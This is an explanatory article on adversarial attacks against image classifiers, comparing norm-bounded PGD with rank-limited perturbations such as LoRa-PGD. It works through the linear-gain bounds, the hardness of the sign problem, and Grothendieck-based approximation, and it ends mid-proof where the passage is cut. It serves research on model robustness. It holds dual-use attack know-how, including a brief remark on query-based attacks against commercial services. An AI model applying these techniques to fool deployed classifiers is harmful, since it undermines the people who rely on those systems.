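# Adversarial perturbations limited in both norm and rank, and how they compare with unstructured attacks

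## What do a norm budget and a rank limit each forbid?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a trained model's input to cause an error. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, networks that label pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example, in which a network recognises a panda in one picture but misclassifies a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first observed the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found their perturbations by maximising the network's prediction error, and noticed that the same perturbation could mislead a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the weakness to the roughly linear behaviour of networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial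 Examples* (2014). In a linear function of many thousands of pixels, tiny changes that all move the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) define an adversarial example as an altered input x + δ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of the original input x. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the perturbation δ consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels.

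The second condition is essential. An attacker free to choose any δ could swap the panda for a photograph of a bus, and the model would be right to change its answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start by fixing a set S of allowed perturbations, the constraint set. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

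where y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

S is usually a ball, the set of every δ whose size in some norm is at most a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can change some values more by changing others less. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour pictures with values between 0 and 1, and call this a typical figure. The ball then includes a perturbation that changes every value by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, as well as one that changes a single value by half its full range.

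For a deep network the loss has many local peaks, so attackers settle for a good approximate answer. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step that raises the loss, returns to the constraint set if the step has left it, and repeats. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative loss.) Under an ℓ∞ budget the update is

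x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the return to the constraint set. The sign makes every pixel with a non-zero gradient move by the same amount, up or down. Under an ℓ2 budget the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

Mądry and colleagues built a defence from the same procedure. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs each training picture with PGD and then updates the model on the perturbed version, so that the parameters come to minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause. Their best model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 model kept 46%. In principle, if the loss is small for every δ in S, no allowed perturbation works, but PGD searches only part of S. To estimate how much it might miss, they restarted it from 100,000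 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were tightly bunched, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do significantly better. This is decent evidence about where PGD ends up, but it doesn't show whether a search confined to perturbations of a particular form would end up somewhere else.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Savostianova and colleagues instead compute the share of pictures whose predicted class does not change, whether or not it was right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pictures right, and an attack moves 40 of those to a wrong class and 5 of the other 10 from one wrong class to another. Robust accuracy is then 50%, while their measure gives 55%. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) also measure attacks against the model's own predictions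 in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, and remark that the distinction is unimportant for very accurate classifiers. It matters more for a model that often errs on clean pictures.

### One colour channel as a matrix

PGD is usually written to treat an image as one long list of numbers. Savostianova and colleagues object that this flattening hides the arrangement of the pixels. If the values of one colour channel are kept in their grid, the perturbation of that channel is a matrix with N rows and M columns, which can be analysed with standard linear algebra.

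The simplest non-zero matrix is a rank-one pattern, whose entry at row i, column j is the product of the i-th number in a column u and the j-th number in a row v. Every row is therefore a multiple of v. The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as a weighted sum of mutually orthogonal rank-one patterns, each of unit size. The non-negative weights σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values, and the rank is how many of them are non-zero.

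Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, set out how the common matrix norms follow from these weights. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁. The Frobenius norm is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + …, and it equals the ℓ2 norm of the pixel changes. The nuclear norm is the plain sum σ₁ + σ₂ + …. For a matrix of rank at most r,

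spectral ≤ Frobenius ≤ nuclear ≤ √r × Frobenius.

The Frobenius norm is at most the nuclear norm because the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is the sum of their squares plus non-negative cross terms. The nuclear norm is at most √r times the Frobenius norm by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when all r singular values are the same. So the Frobenius norm of a perturbation determines its nuclear norm only up to a factor of √r. For a full-rank channel, that factor is about 5.7 at 32 by 32 pixels and about 15 at 224 by 224, the size at which many networks process photographs.

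A small case shows both ends of the range. Let each entry below be a change of +ε or −ε to one pixel.

```
stripes          mixed signs
+ − + −          + + + +
+ − + −          + − + −
+ − + −          + + − −
+ − + −          + − − +
```

All four rows of the stripe pattern are equal, so its rank is one. In the mixed pattern, any two rows are orthogonal (their entry-by-entry products sum to zero), so no row is a linear combination of the others and the rank is four, the highest possible.

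| | Stripes | Mixed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (ℓ∞) | ε | ε |
| Frobenius norm (ℓ2) | 4ε | 4ε |
| Spectral norm | 4ε | 2ε |
| Nuclear norm | 4ε | 8ε |
| Rank | 1 | 4 |

Every pixel changes by the same amount in both patterns, so a pixel-norm budget allows either both or neither. A rank limit of one allows the stripes at any strength but excludes the mixed pattern, however faint.

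Rank is a poor measure of how simple a pattern looks. A checkerboard of single pixels looks busy but has rank one, because each row is either the first row or its negative. A diagonal line one pixel wide looks simpler but has full rank, and rotating it to lie along a row reduces its rank to one. Recht and colleagues mention the same defect in SVD image compression, where rotating a picture changes the length of its description.

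### The two limits together

Savostianova and colleagues combine the restrictions in a single problem. For an image X with label Y, the attacker must

maximise L(f(X + δ), Y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, rank(δ) ≤ r, and X + δ still a valid image,

where f is the model. Their norm covers the whole image, while their construction limits the rank of each colour channel separately, so the three channels may carry three different sets of patterns. The last condition keeps every value in the range that a pixel can take, normally 0 to 1.

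Neither limit implies the other. A rank limit doesn't restrict the size of a perturbation, since adding the same constant to every pixel is a rank-one change however large the constant is. A norm budget restricts size but lets the attacker use all N × M directions. Recht and colleagues count r(N + M − r) free parameters in an N × M matrix of rank r. A 32 by 32 channel therefore has 183 free parameters at rank 3, compared with 1,024 for an unrestricted perturbation, and a 224 by 224 channel has 9,372 at rank 22, compared with 50,176. In both cases, limiting the rank to about a tenth of its maximum leaves the attacker a little under a fifth of the free parameters.

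A norm ball is convex, since by the triangle inequality the straight line between two allowed perturbations stays inside it. The set of matrices of rank at most r is not convex. For example, averaging the vertical stripes above with the same stripes turned on their side gives a matrix of rank two. Scaling a perturbation down keeps its rank, but averaging two perturbations generally raises it. Much of optimisation theory relies on convexity, and rank problems can be very hard without it. Recht and colleagues note that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a system of linear equations is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. It is still easy to find the rank-r matrix nearest to a given one in Frobenius norm, by keeping the given matrix's r largest singular values and setting the rest to zero.

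The usual convex substitute for rank is the nuclear norm, which is the closest convex lower bound on rank for matrices of spectral norm at most one. The FWnucl attack in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) therefore searches a nuclear-norm ball. This constraint favours low rank but does not require it. A nuclear-norm budget of 4ε allows the stripes at strength ε, but also the full-rank mixed pattern at strength ε/2.

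### Three things called "low-rank"

Papers on adversarial perturbations use "low-rank" and "low-dimensional" for at least three properties, and an argument about one does not apply to the others.

Matrix rank, as defined above, is a property of a single perturbation laid out as a grid. LoRa-PGD, the attack by Savostianova and colleagues, is low-rank in this sense.

A perturbation may also have to stay in a fixed subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues study perturbations confined to a k-dimensional subspace V of a d-dimensional input space, where k is much smaller than d. In one experiment, Godfrey and colleagues pick a random set of pixel values and let PGD change only those. This constraint treats the image as a flat list of numbers, and V is chosen before the search for δ begins. It does not itself limit the perturbation's matrix rank. The 224 pixels on the diagonal of a 224 by 224 channel span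 only 224 of its 50,176 dimensions, yet changing all of them gives a matrix of full rank. Conversely, no subspace smaller than the whole space contains all the rank-one matrices, because every single-pixel change has rank one and together these changes span the space.

Dohmatob and colleagues point out that if the subspace V is orthogonal to the gradient at some picture, moving within V never brings that picture closer to the decision boundary, the border where the model's answer changes. A badly chosen subspace can therefore be useless to an attacker. A rank limit doesn't cause this problem, because the gradient of a channel is itself a matrix, and unless it is zero, a small enough step along its strongest rank-one pattern raises the loss, provided the pixels have room to change.

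The third property is the number of dimensions that the perturbations of many different images span together. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, rescaled each to unit length, and made them the columns of a matrix. For CaffeNet, an image classifier, the singular values of this matrix fell quickly, while those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly, so different images share many of their vulnerable directions. The researchers then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to new images. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same ℓ2 norm drawn from the whole space.

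The dimension of a subspace is different from the matrix rank of a single perturbation. Shuffling the pixels of every image with the same permutation doesn't change the dimension or the singular values that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed, but it can greatly change the matrix rank, because that depends on which pixels share a row or column.

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) blur the difference between a perturbation that lies in a low-dimensional subspace and one that has low rank as a matrix. Their theoretical argument treats the network as linear near the image. The smallest perturbation that lets a rival class overtake the correct one is then a multiple of w, the difference between the gradients of the two class scores. It therefore lies in the span of C gradients, where C is the number of classes. Since C is typically far below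 the number of pixels, they conclude that the perturbation is low-rank. Given the linear approximation, they are right about the subspace, but this puts no useful limit on matrix rank, because w can have any rank when laid out as a grid. Even if C did limit the rank, the limit would have no effect for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, because a channel of the usual size can have a rank of at most 224.

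Yet Liu and colleagues infer from this argument that a trainer could store PGD perturbations as products of two thin matrices, which is possible only if the matrix rank is low. The theorem does not support that inference, so they need their separate measurements of singular values. They use the word in another sense for their own attack, which draws its search directions from a space learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data. Such a space may be curved.

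These attacks limit the rank of a change to the input, whereas LoRA, the fine-tuning method from which they take their terminology, limits the rank of a change to the model's weights and leaves the input unchanged.

### Why anyone restricts the form

Storage is the most straightforward reason to limit rank. A perturbation of rank r is the product of an N by r matrix and an r by M matrix, so a channel needs r(N + M) stored numbers instead of N × M. (This is slightly more than the count of free parameters above, because different pairs of factors can give the same product.) Savostianova and colleagues have adversarial training in mind, where a trainer might compute perturbations in advance and store them. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, perturbations at 10% of the maximum rank took up 19% of the memory of ordinary ones, those at 30% took up 63%, and those at 50% saved nothing. For square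 images, the break-even point is half the maximum rank at any resolution. The saving applies only to storage, because the network still processes a full-size image.

A second motive is to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker who cannot see gradients has to estimate them by querying the model repeatedly, and Liu and colleagues note that queries to a commercial service cost money and can set off its intrusion alarms. Searching fewer directions should take fewer queries. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack named SimBA, which succeeds on ImageNet with a probability above 98.6% while perturbing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of roughly 150,000. This is good evidence that attacks can succeed in small subspaces, but not that they can succeed with low matrix rank, because pixels scattered at random over a grid generally produce a high-rank matrix.

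Low-rank attacks could also help test defences. Kazemi and colleagues worry that some defences work only because ordinary perturbations lack a pattern. Their example is a defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in again by matrix estimation, which assumes the underlying matrix is close to low-rank. Natural images fit this assumption fairly well but unstructured perturbations don't, so the reconstruction tends to remove the perturbations. A low-rank perturbation might survive. A later version of the work, *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021), adds that structured perturbations could also be used in adversarial training.

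Kazemi and colleagues extend the concern to certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation inside a given pixel-norm ball changes the model's prediction. That proof also covers low-rank perturbations inside the ball, so the concern applies only when the attacker leaves the ball, for instance by using a nuclear-norm budget that permits larger changes to the pixels. An adversarially trained model has no such proof, so even a low-rank attack inside the ball is a useful test, because training on the perturbations PGD found may not have protected the model against others in the same ball.

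## What does a rank limit cost the attacker when the norm budget stays the same?

Every perturbation that satisfies both a norm budget and a rank limit also satisfies the norm budget alone. The highest loss an attacker can reach under both limits is therefore at most the highest loss under the budget by itself:

max L over {‖δ‖ ≤ ε, rank(δ) ≤ r} ≤ max L over {‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

For any model, loss and norm, a rank limit can't raise the maximum loss an attacker can reach at a given norm budget, because every low-rank perturbation within the budget is also available to an unrestricted attacker. Likewise, if a low-rank perturbation changes the model's prediction on a picture, an unrestricted attacker can use the same perturbation. So if a low-rank attack beats an unrestricted attack at the same budget, the unrestricted search failed to find a stronger perturbation that was within its reach.

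A rank-limited attack can leave fewer predictions unchanged than an unstructured attack with the same norm budget. Savostianova and colleagues ran PGD and LoRa-PGD for ten gradient steps each on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On a model without adversarial training, PGD left 1.8% of predictions unchanged, while LoRa-PGD at half the maximum rank left between 0.9% and 1.7%, depending on its starting point. At 0.9%, LoRa-PGD must have changed the prediction on at least 45 pictures where PGD had failed. LoRa-PGD ends by clipping pixel values to the valid range, but this only shrinks the changes, so its perturbations still fall within PGD's ℓ2 budget. The result therefore shows that ten steps of PGD failed to find some successful attacks within that budget. It does not show that low-rank perturbations do more harm than others of the same size.

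PGD maximises a loss, but the score counts changed predictions, so the fault need not lie in PGD's steps. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose one perturbation gives three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the correct class first, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher loss, but only the second causes an error. With three or more classes, even an attack that maximised the loss perfectly could in principle cause fewer errors than a restricted attack.

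When LoRa-PGD does worse than PGD, the result is harder to interpret. On the same model, LoRa-PGD at a tenth of the maximum rank left 7% to 8% of predictions unchanged, compared with 1.8% for PGD. The rank limit may have excluded successful perturbations, or LoRa-PGD may have failed to find them. Its search is certainly imperfect. Raising the rank limit should never weaken the attack, yet on one ImageNet model LoRa-PGD left 44.4% of predictions unchanged at 40% of the maximum rank and 44.6% at 50%. A measured gap between two attacks therefore combines the effect of the rank limit with the errors of both searches. Simplifying the loss until the problem can be solved exactly helps isolate the effect of the limit.

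### The cost when the loss is linear

For a small perturbation of one colour channel,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨G, δ⟩,

where G is the gradient of the loss laid out as a matrix, and ⟨G, δ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of G and δ. This sum is the attacker's gain. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of G, and s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … those of δ. A standard result, von Neumann's trace inequality, gives

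⟨G, δ⟩ ≤ σ₁s₁ + σ₂s₂ + …,

with equality when δ consists of the same rank-one patterns as G, in the same order. The attacker should therefore copy the gradient's patterns, and only has to decide how much weight to give each one. A rank limit of r allows at most r non-zero weights.

Under a Frobenius budget, the weights must satisfy s₁² + … + s_r² ≤ ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice makes them proportional to the gradient's own singular values, and the gain is

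ε √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²).

The best perturbation is then a rescaled copy of the rank-r matrix nearest to G.

A spectral-norm budget limits each weight to ε separately. The attacker sets all r weights to ε and gains

ε (σ₁ + … + σ_r).

Without a rank limit, both sums run over all the singular values. Suppose a gradient has the singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1:

| Rank limit | Gain, Frobenius budget | Share of full gain | Gain, spectral budget | Share of full gain |
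|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4ε | 80% | 4ε | 44% |
| 2 | 4.47ε | 89% | 6ε | 67% |
| 3 | 4.90ε | 98% | 8ε | 89% |
| None | 5ε | 100% | 9ε | 100% |

The rank-one gain is the same in both cases, since a rank-one matrix has equal Frobenius and spectral norms. What differs is how much the attacker gives up. Under a Frobenius budget, an attacker who drops the three weaker patterns can spend their share of the budget on the strongest one. Under a spectral budget each pattern has its own allowance, and the allowance of a dropped pattern goes to waste. (Under a nuclear-norm budget the best linear answer already has rank one, as Kazemi and colleagues note, so a rank limit costs nothing.)

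Because the gain is proportional to ε, these shares can also be used to calculate how much extra budget would make up for the rank limit. In the example, a rank-one attacker needs a 25% larger budget to match the unrestricted gain under the Frobenius norm, and a 125% larger budget under the spectral norm.

The share of the gain an attacker keeps under a rank limit depends as much on the singular values as on the norm. If all N singular values are equal, an attacker limited to rank r keeps √(r/N) of the gain under a Frobenius budget and r/N under a spectral one. For a 32 by 32 channel at rank 3, these shares are 31% and 9%, respectively. If each singular value is instead half the one before, they rise to 99% and 88%. For a colour image with one ℓ2 budget shared among the channels, the sum under the root includes the r largest singular values of every channel.

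### Rank one under an ℓ∞ budget

Without a rank limit, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient. The perturbation is δ = ε · sign(G), and the gain is ε times the sum of all |G_ij|. The sign matrix can have any rank, whatever the rank of G.

Now require rank one. Each entry of δ is then a product a_i b_j, and after rescaling the two factors every a_i lies between −1 and 1 and every b_j between −ε and ε. The gain is linear in each of these numbers when the others stay fixed, so pushing a number to one end of its range never lowers the gain. The attacker can do this to all of them in turn and lose nothing. The best perturbation therefore has the form δ_ij = ε x_i y_j, where every x_i and y_j is +1 or −1, and the gain is ε times

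‖G‖∞→1 = max Σ G_ij x_i y_j over all choices of signs.

This quantity is the ∞→1 norm of G. Every pixel still moves by the full ε, but each row of the perturbation must follow either a common sign pattern or its negative. In a 32 by 32 channel, the attacker chooses 64 signs instead of 1,024.

Limiting the attacker to rank one can halve the gain. When the gradient is the mixed-signs pattern of ±1 entries from the previous section's table, an unrestricted attacker gains 16ε, but the best rank-one attacker gains only 8ε, for example with row signs and column signs both equal to (+, +, +, −). No rank-one perturbation does better. A 4 by 4 perturbation with entries of size at most ε has Frobenius norm at most 4ε, and the gradient's largest singular value is 2, so the Frobenius formula caps the gain at 8ε.

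A 4 × 4 gradient with 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 everywhere else also has singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2, so a rank-one attack under a Frobenius budget again keeps half of the gain. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a rank-one attack loses nothing on this gradient, because brightening every pixel by ε is a rank-one change and achieves the full gain of 8ε. The gradient is zero off the diagonal, so the attacker can change those pixels to lower the rank without affecting the gain. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so these changes don't reduce how much the attacker can change the diagonal pixels. The loss under ℓ∞ therefore depends on where the gradient's entries lie as well as on its singular values.

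Finding the best signs is the difficult part. Once the attacker has chosen the column signs, the best row signs follow, because each x_i should match the sign of its row's sum. This leaves 2^(N−1) column patterns to try, since reversing all the signs changes nothing. For a 32 by 32 channel that is about two billion patterns, which is feasible to search once but impractical to search at every step for every picture. For a 224 by 224 channel it is about 10^67.

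Alon and Naor show in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality* that an efficient algorithm for computing the ∞→1 norm exactly is unlikely to exist. They start from the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Their matrix has one column for each point and two rows for each edge. One row has +1 at one end of the edge and −1 at the other, and the second row reverses these signs. If both ends of an edge receive the same column sign, both row sums are zero. If they receive opposite signs, the row sums are 2 and −2, and the edge contributes 4. The ∞→1 norm is therefore four times the size of the maximum cut, so an efficient algorithm for the norm would also solve the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A variant of the argument with directed graphs shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm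 can guarantee more than 12/13 of the best value, or about 92%.

Under a Frobenius budget, one singular value decomposition solves the linear version of the attacker's problem. Even this linear version becomes intractable in the worst case when the perturbation must have rank one and the budget is ℓ∞, though it might be easier for gradients from real networks.

### Approximating the best signs

Alon and Naor get a guaranteed approximation by enlarging the problem. They replace each sign x_i with a unit vector u_i and each sign y_j with a unit vector v_j, in a space with as many dimensions as G has rows and columns together, and then maximise

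Σ G_ij (u_i · v_j).

This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently to any desired precision. A sign is a unit vector in one dimension, so the new maximum is at least ‖G‖∞→1. Grothendieck's inequality shows that it is at most K_G‖G‖∞→1, where the Grothendieck constant K_G does not depend on the matrix or its size.

To turn the vectors into signs, the attacker can draw a random direction z and take the sign of each vector's component along z. The average value of x_i y_j is then (2/π) arcsin(u_i · v_j), which is always close to a fixed multiple of u_i · v_j. But G has both positive and negative entries, and when large terms nearly cancel, small errors in them can exceed the sum. Alon and Naor therefore use a construction due to Krivine. Before drawing z, they replace the vectors with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c u_i · v_j),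 where c = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.88. The sine cancels the arcsine, so the average of x_i y_j is exactly 2c/π ≈ 0.56 times u_i · v_j, and the whole sum shrinks by the same factor. A larger c would make the new vectors longer than 1. On average, the resulting signs give the attacker at least 56% of the best rank-one gain.

Nobody knows the exact value of K_G. *Grothendieck-type Inequalities in Combinatorial Optimization* (Khot and Naor, 2011) gave a lower bound of 1.676 and an upper bound of 1.782. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound to 6π/11, about 1.7135. *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck constant* (Peng, 2026) lowered the upper bound slightly, using a construction and checking software that Peng credits to the AI model GPT-6 Astra. These refinements would make little difference to an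 attacker, but K_G itself limits how well the norm can be estimated. Khot and Naor explain that, under the Unique Games Conjecture (an unproven assumption about how hard it is to satisfy most equations in certain systems), no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the norm within a factor smaller than K_G.

An attacker without a rank limit can also use the semidefinite solution to build a perturbation. The inner product of two unit vectors lies between −1 and 1, so the matrix with entries ε(u_i · v_j) is an allowed ℓ∞ perturbation, usually of rank above one. By Grothendieck's inequality, no perturbation of this form gains more than about 1.78 times as much as the best rank-one perturbation, although the full sign matrix can gain far more.

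### A gradient with random signs

Suppose every entry of an N by N gradient is +1 or −1 at random. An unrestricted ℓ∞ attacker gains N²ε. The rank-one problem is then the Gale–Berlekamp switching game. In the late 1960s, Elwyn Berlekamp built a 10 by 10 array of lights at Bell Telephone Laboratories, with a switch for each row and each column that reversed every light in that line. The player tries to turn on as many lights as possible. If +1 stands for a lit bulb, the number of lights on minus the number off is Σ G_ij x_i y_j.

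*Geometric Variants of the Gale–Berlekamp Switching Game* (Dumitrescu, 2024) gives proofs of upper and lower bounds. The proof of the lower bound chooses the column signs at random. Each row then holds N random signs, whatever its original entries, and their sum has an average absolute value of about √(2N/π). Each row sign is then chosen to make that row's sum positive. The total over all N rows averages about 0.80 N^1.5, so some choice of signs reaches at least this much. The argument works for every sign matrix.

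The upper bound starts with row and column signs fixed before the gradient is drawn. The gain divided by ε is then a sum of N² independent random signs, and it exceeds λ with probability less than exp(−λ²/(2N²)). With λ = 2√(ln 2) N^1.5, about 1.665 N^1.5, this is below 2^(−2N). There are 2^(2N) ways to choose the signs, so the chance that any of them gives a value above λ is less than one. This proves only that some gradients stay below the bound. But reversing all the signs gives the same perturbation, so only half the choices need counting, and raising the constant from 1.665 to 1.7 then brings the chance of an exception below 8% at N = 32.

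Dividing by N² gives the share of the full gain that a rank-one attacker keeps, which is between about 0.80/√N and 1.67/√N. This is 14% to 29% for N = 32 and 5% to 11% for N = 224. Some gradients favour the attacker less than random ones usually do. *Upper bounds for the constants of Bennett's inequality* cites a bound of N^1.5 for Hadamard matrices, which are sign matrices whose rows are all orthogonal, like the mixed-signs pattern. With that bound, a rank-one attacker keeps at most 17.7% of the full gain at N = 32.

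The calculation extends to higher ranks. To use rank r, the attacker can divide the columns into r blocks and solve a separate rank-one problem in each. Each row then contributes r shorter sums, and the same averaging argument gives a share of about 0.80√(r/N). For an upper bound, a perturbation with entries of size at most ε has Frobenius norm at most Nε, so the Frobenius formula limits the gain to Nε√(σ₁² + … + σ_r²). The largest singular value of a random sign matrix is about 2√N, which limits the share to about 2√(r/N). For a 32 by 32 channel at rank 3, the attacker keeps between about 24% and 61%. Both bounds depend on r/N, so a rank limit set as a fixed proportion of the maximum need not weaken the attack more for larger pictures.

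Modelling a gradient's signs as random is pessimistic for the attacker. Neighbouring pixels often affect a network's output in similar ways, and a rank limit would weaken the attack much less if the signs followed a few row and column patterns.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The share of the loss increase that a rank-limited attack retains can differ from the share of successful attacks it retains. For the gradient with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1 under a Frobenius budget of ε, a rank-one attack is enough if a picture changes class once the loss has risen by 3ε, so the rank limit makes no difference to the outcome. If the threshold is 4.8ε, the attacker needs rank three, and if it is 4.95ε, only an unrestricted attack succeeds. When the budget is much larger than most pictures require, even a severe rank limit may barely affect the attack's success rate.

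The loss also curves inside the norm ball, which the linear formulas ignore. Suppose a gradient has only two non-zero singular values, 4 and 2. The formulas give a gain of 4ε for rank one and 4.47ε without a rank limit, so the rank-one attacker gets 89% of the unrestricted gain. Now suppose the loss stops rising along the stronger pattern once its weight reaches ε/2. An unrestricted attacker puts ε/2 on that pattern and the rest of the norm budget on the other, for a gain of 3.73ε. The best rank-one perturbation overlaps equally with both patterns and gains 3ε, so the share falls to 80%. Curvature can also favour the low-rank attacker, if the loss rises increasingly fast along the strongest pattern. Where the gradient is zero or nearly zero, as it can be when a model is extremely confident, the formulas give no useful guidance about any rank.

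The valid range of pixel values causes a different problem. A black pixel cannot get darker, so the best low-rank perturbation under a Frobenius budget may push some pixels out of range. Like an ℓ∞ budget, the range limits each pixel separately, so singular value decomposition no longer gives the solution directly. Kazemi and colleagues met this difficulty even with the convex nuclear-norm ball. They called the linear problem over the intersection of the ball and the pixel range "non-trivial", ignored the range during the search, and clipped only the final picture.

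## How is a perturbation that satisfies both constraints computed?

When the loss is linear and the budget limits the Frobenius norm, one singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best low-rank perturbation. A real network's gradient changes as the image changes, so an attack has to take several steps. Adding a gradient to a low-rank matrix generally raises its rank. An attacker can prevent this by writing the perturbation as a product of two thin matrices, because the product's rank can't exceed their width. The alternatives are to let the rank grow and reduce it later, or to build the perturbation from a few rank-one matrices.

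### Searching over two thin factors

LoRa-PGD stores two factors for each colour channel, a matrix U with N rows and r columns and a matrix V with r rows and M columns. The perturbation is a multiple of their product UV, so its rank is at most r whatever numbers U and V contain. Savostianova and colleagues give the following procedure, in which the length of a matrix means its Frobenius norm over all the channels of one image:

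1. Choose starting values for U and V, and scale each factor to length 1.
2. Multiply U by V in every channel, and rescale the result so that its norm equals the budget ε.
3. Add this perturbation to the picture, clamp every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to U and with respect to V. Divide each gradient by its length and add it to its factor.
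5. Return to step 2. After the last round (the tenth, in their experiments), form the perturbation once more, add it to the picture and clamp.

The two gradients are cheap once the attacker has the ordinary one. If G is the gradient with respect to the product UV, the chain rule gives GVᵀ for U and UᵀG for V, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Suppose U moves by a small multiple a of its gradient and V by a small multiple b of its own. The product then changes by approximately

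a · GVᵀV + b · UUᵀG.

The first term keeps only the part of the gradient whose rows are combinations of the rows of V. The second keeps only the part whose columns are combinations of the columns of U. To a first approximation, the attack therefore leaves out any gradient pattern that shares neither rows with V nor columns with U.

This can leave the search stuck. For example, suppose a linear loss has a gradient with singular values 4 and 2, the rank limit is one, and the attack starts exactly on the weaker pattern. The stronger pattern is orthogonal to it in both rows and columns, so the gradient moves neither factor towards the stronger pattern. The attack stays at its starting point and increases the loss by 2ε, although an increase of 4ε is possible. A random start almost never lands exactly on such a point, but if it barely overlaps with the strongest pattern, the attack may need several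 of its ten steps to find that pattern.

LoRa-PGD has no step size to tune. Because step 2 rescales the product, lengthening U or V doesn't change the loss, so each gradient is at right angles to its factor. Each step has length 1, so a factor that starts at length 1 grows to length √2, then √3, and so on. The first step turns the factor by 45 degrees and the tenth by about 18, so the search becomes finer as it proceeds.

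Savostianova and colleagues try three initialisations. The random one copies LoRA, the fine-tuning method for language models. As Liu and colleagues explain, LoRA sets one factor to zero and fills the other with random numbers, so that the fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the original. LoRa-PGD likewise uses one Gaussian factor and one zero factor, so it begins at the unperturbed picture. Scaling a zero matrix to length 1 means dividing zero by zero, so an implementation needs a safeguard, such as a tiny constant in place of the zero length. If U is the zero factor, the gradient for V is also zero, and only U changes in the first step. The first perturbation is then a multiple of GVᵀV, the gradient filtered through r random row patterns. Three random patterns in a 32 by 32 channel capture on average only about 9% of the gradient's squared length.

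The other two starts use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack that moves every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises the loss. The warm-up initialisation runs FGSM on the model under attack, while the transfer initialisation runs it once on a standard model and reuses the result against other models. In both cases, an SVD reduces the perturbation to rank r before the search begins. Savostianova and colleagues found that the choice of start noticeably affected LoRa-PGD but made no difference to PGD. The formula above would suggest this, since PGD can follow the whole gradient from any start.

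### Cutting an ordinary perturbation down to rank r

An attacker can also run PGD as usual, take the SVD of each channel of the result, and set all but the r largest singular values to zero. Savostianova and colleagues use this as a baseline called rank-projected PGD and report that it is about as effective as LoRa-PGD. They truncate only once, after the last gradient step.

Truncating after every step would turn this into projected gradient descent for the combined problem. The attacker would then need the matrix nearest to a given matrix A among those with rank at most r and Frobenius norm at most ε. Let A_r be A with only its r largest singular values kept. The nearest matrix is A_r if its norm is at most ε, and otherwise A_r scaled down to norm ε.

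To prove this, let D be any matrix of rank at most r and norm t, where t ≤ ε. The squared distance from A to D is

‖A‖² − 2⟨A, D⟩ + t².

By the trace inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gave the best low-rank perturbation for a linear loss, ⟨A, D⟩ is at most t‖A_r‖, and D reaches this value when it is a positive multiple of A_r. For a given t, the smallest possible squared distance is therefore

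‖A‖² − 2t‖A_r‖ + t².

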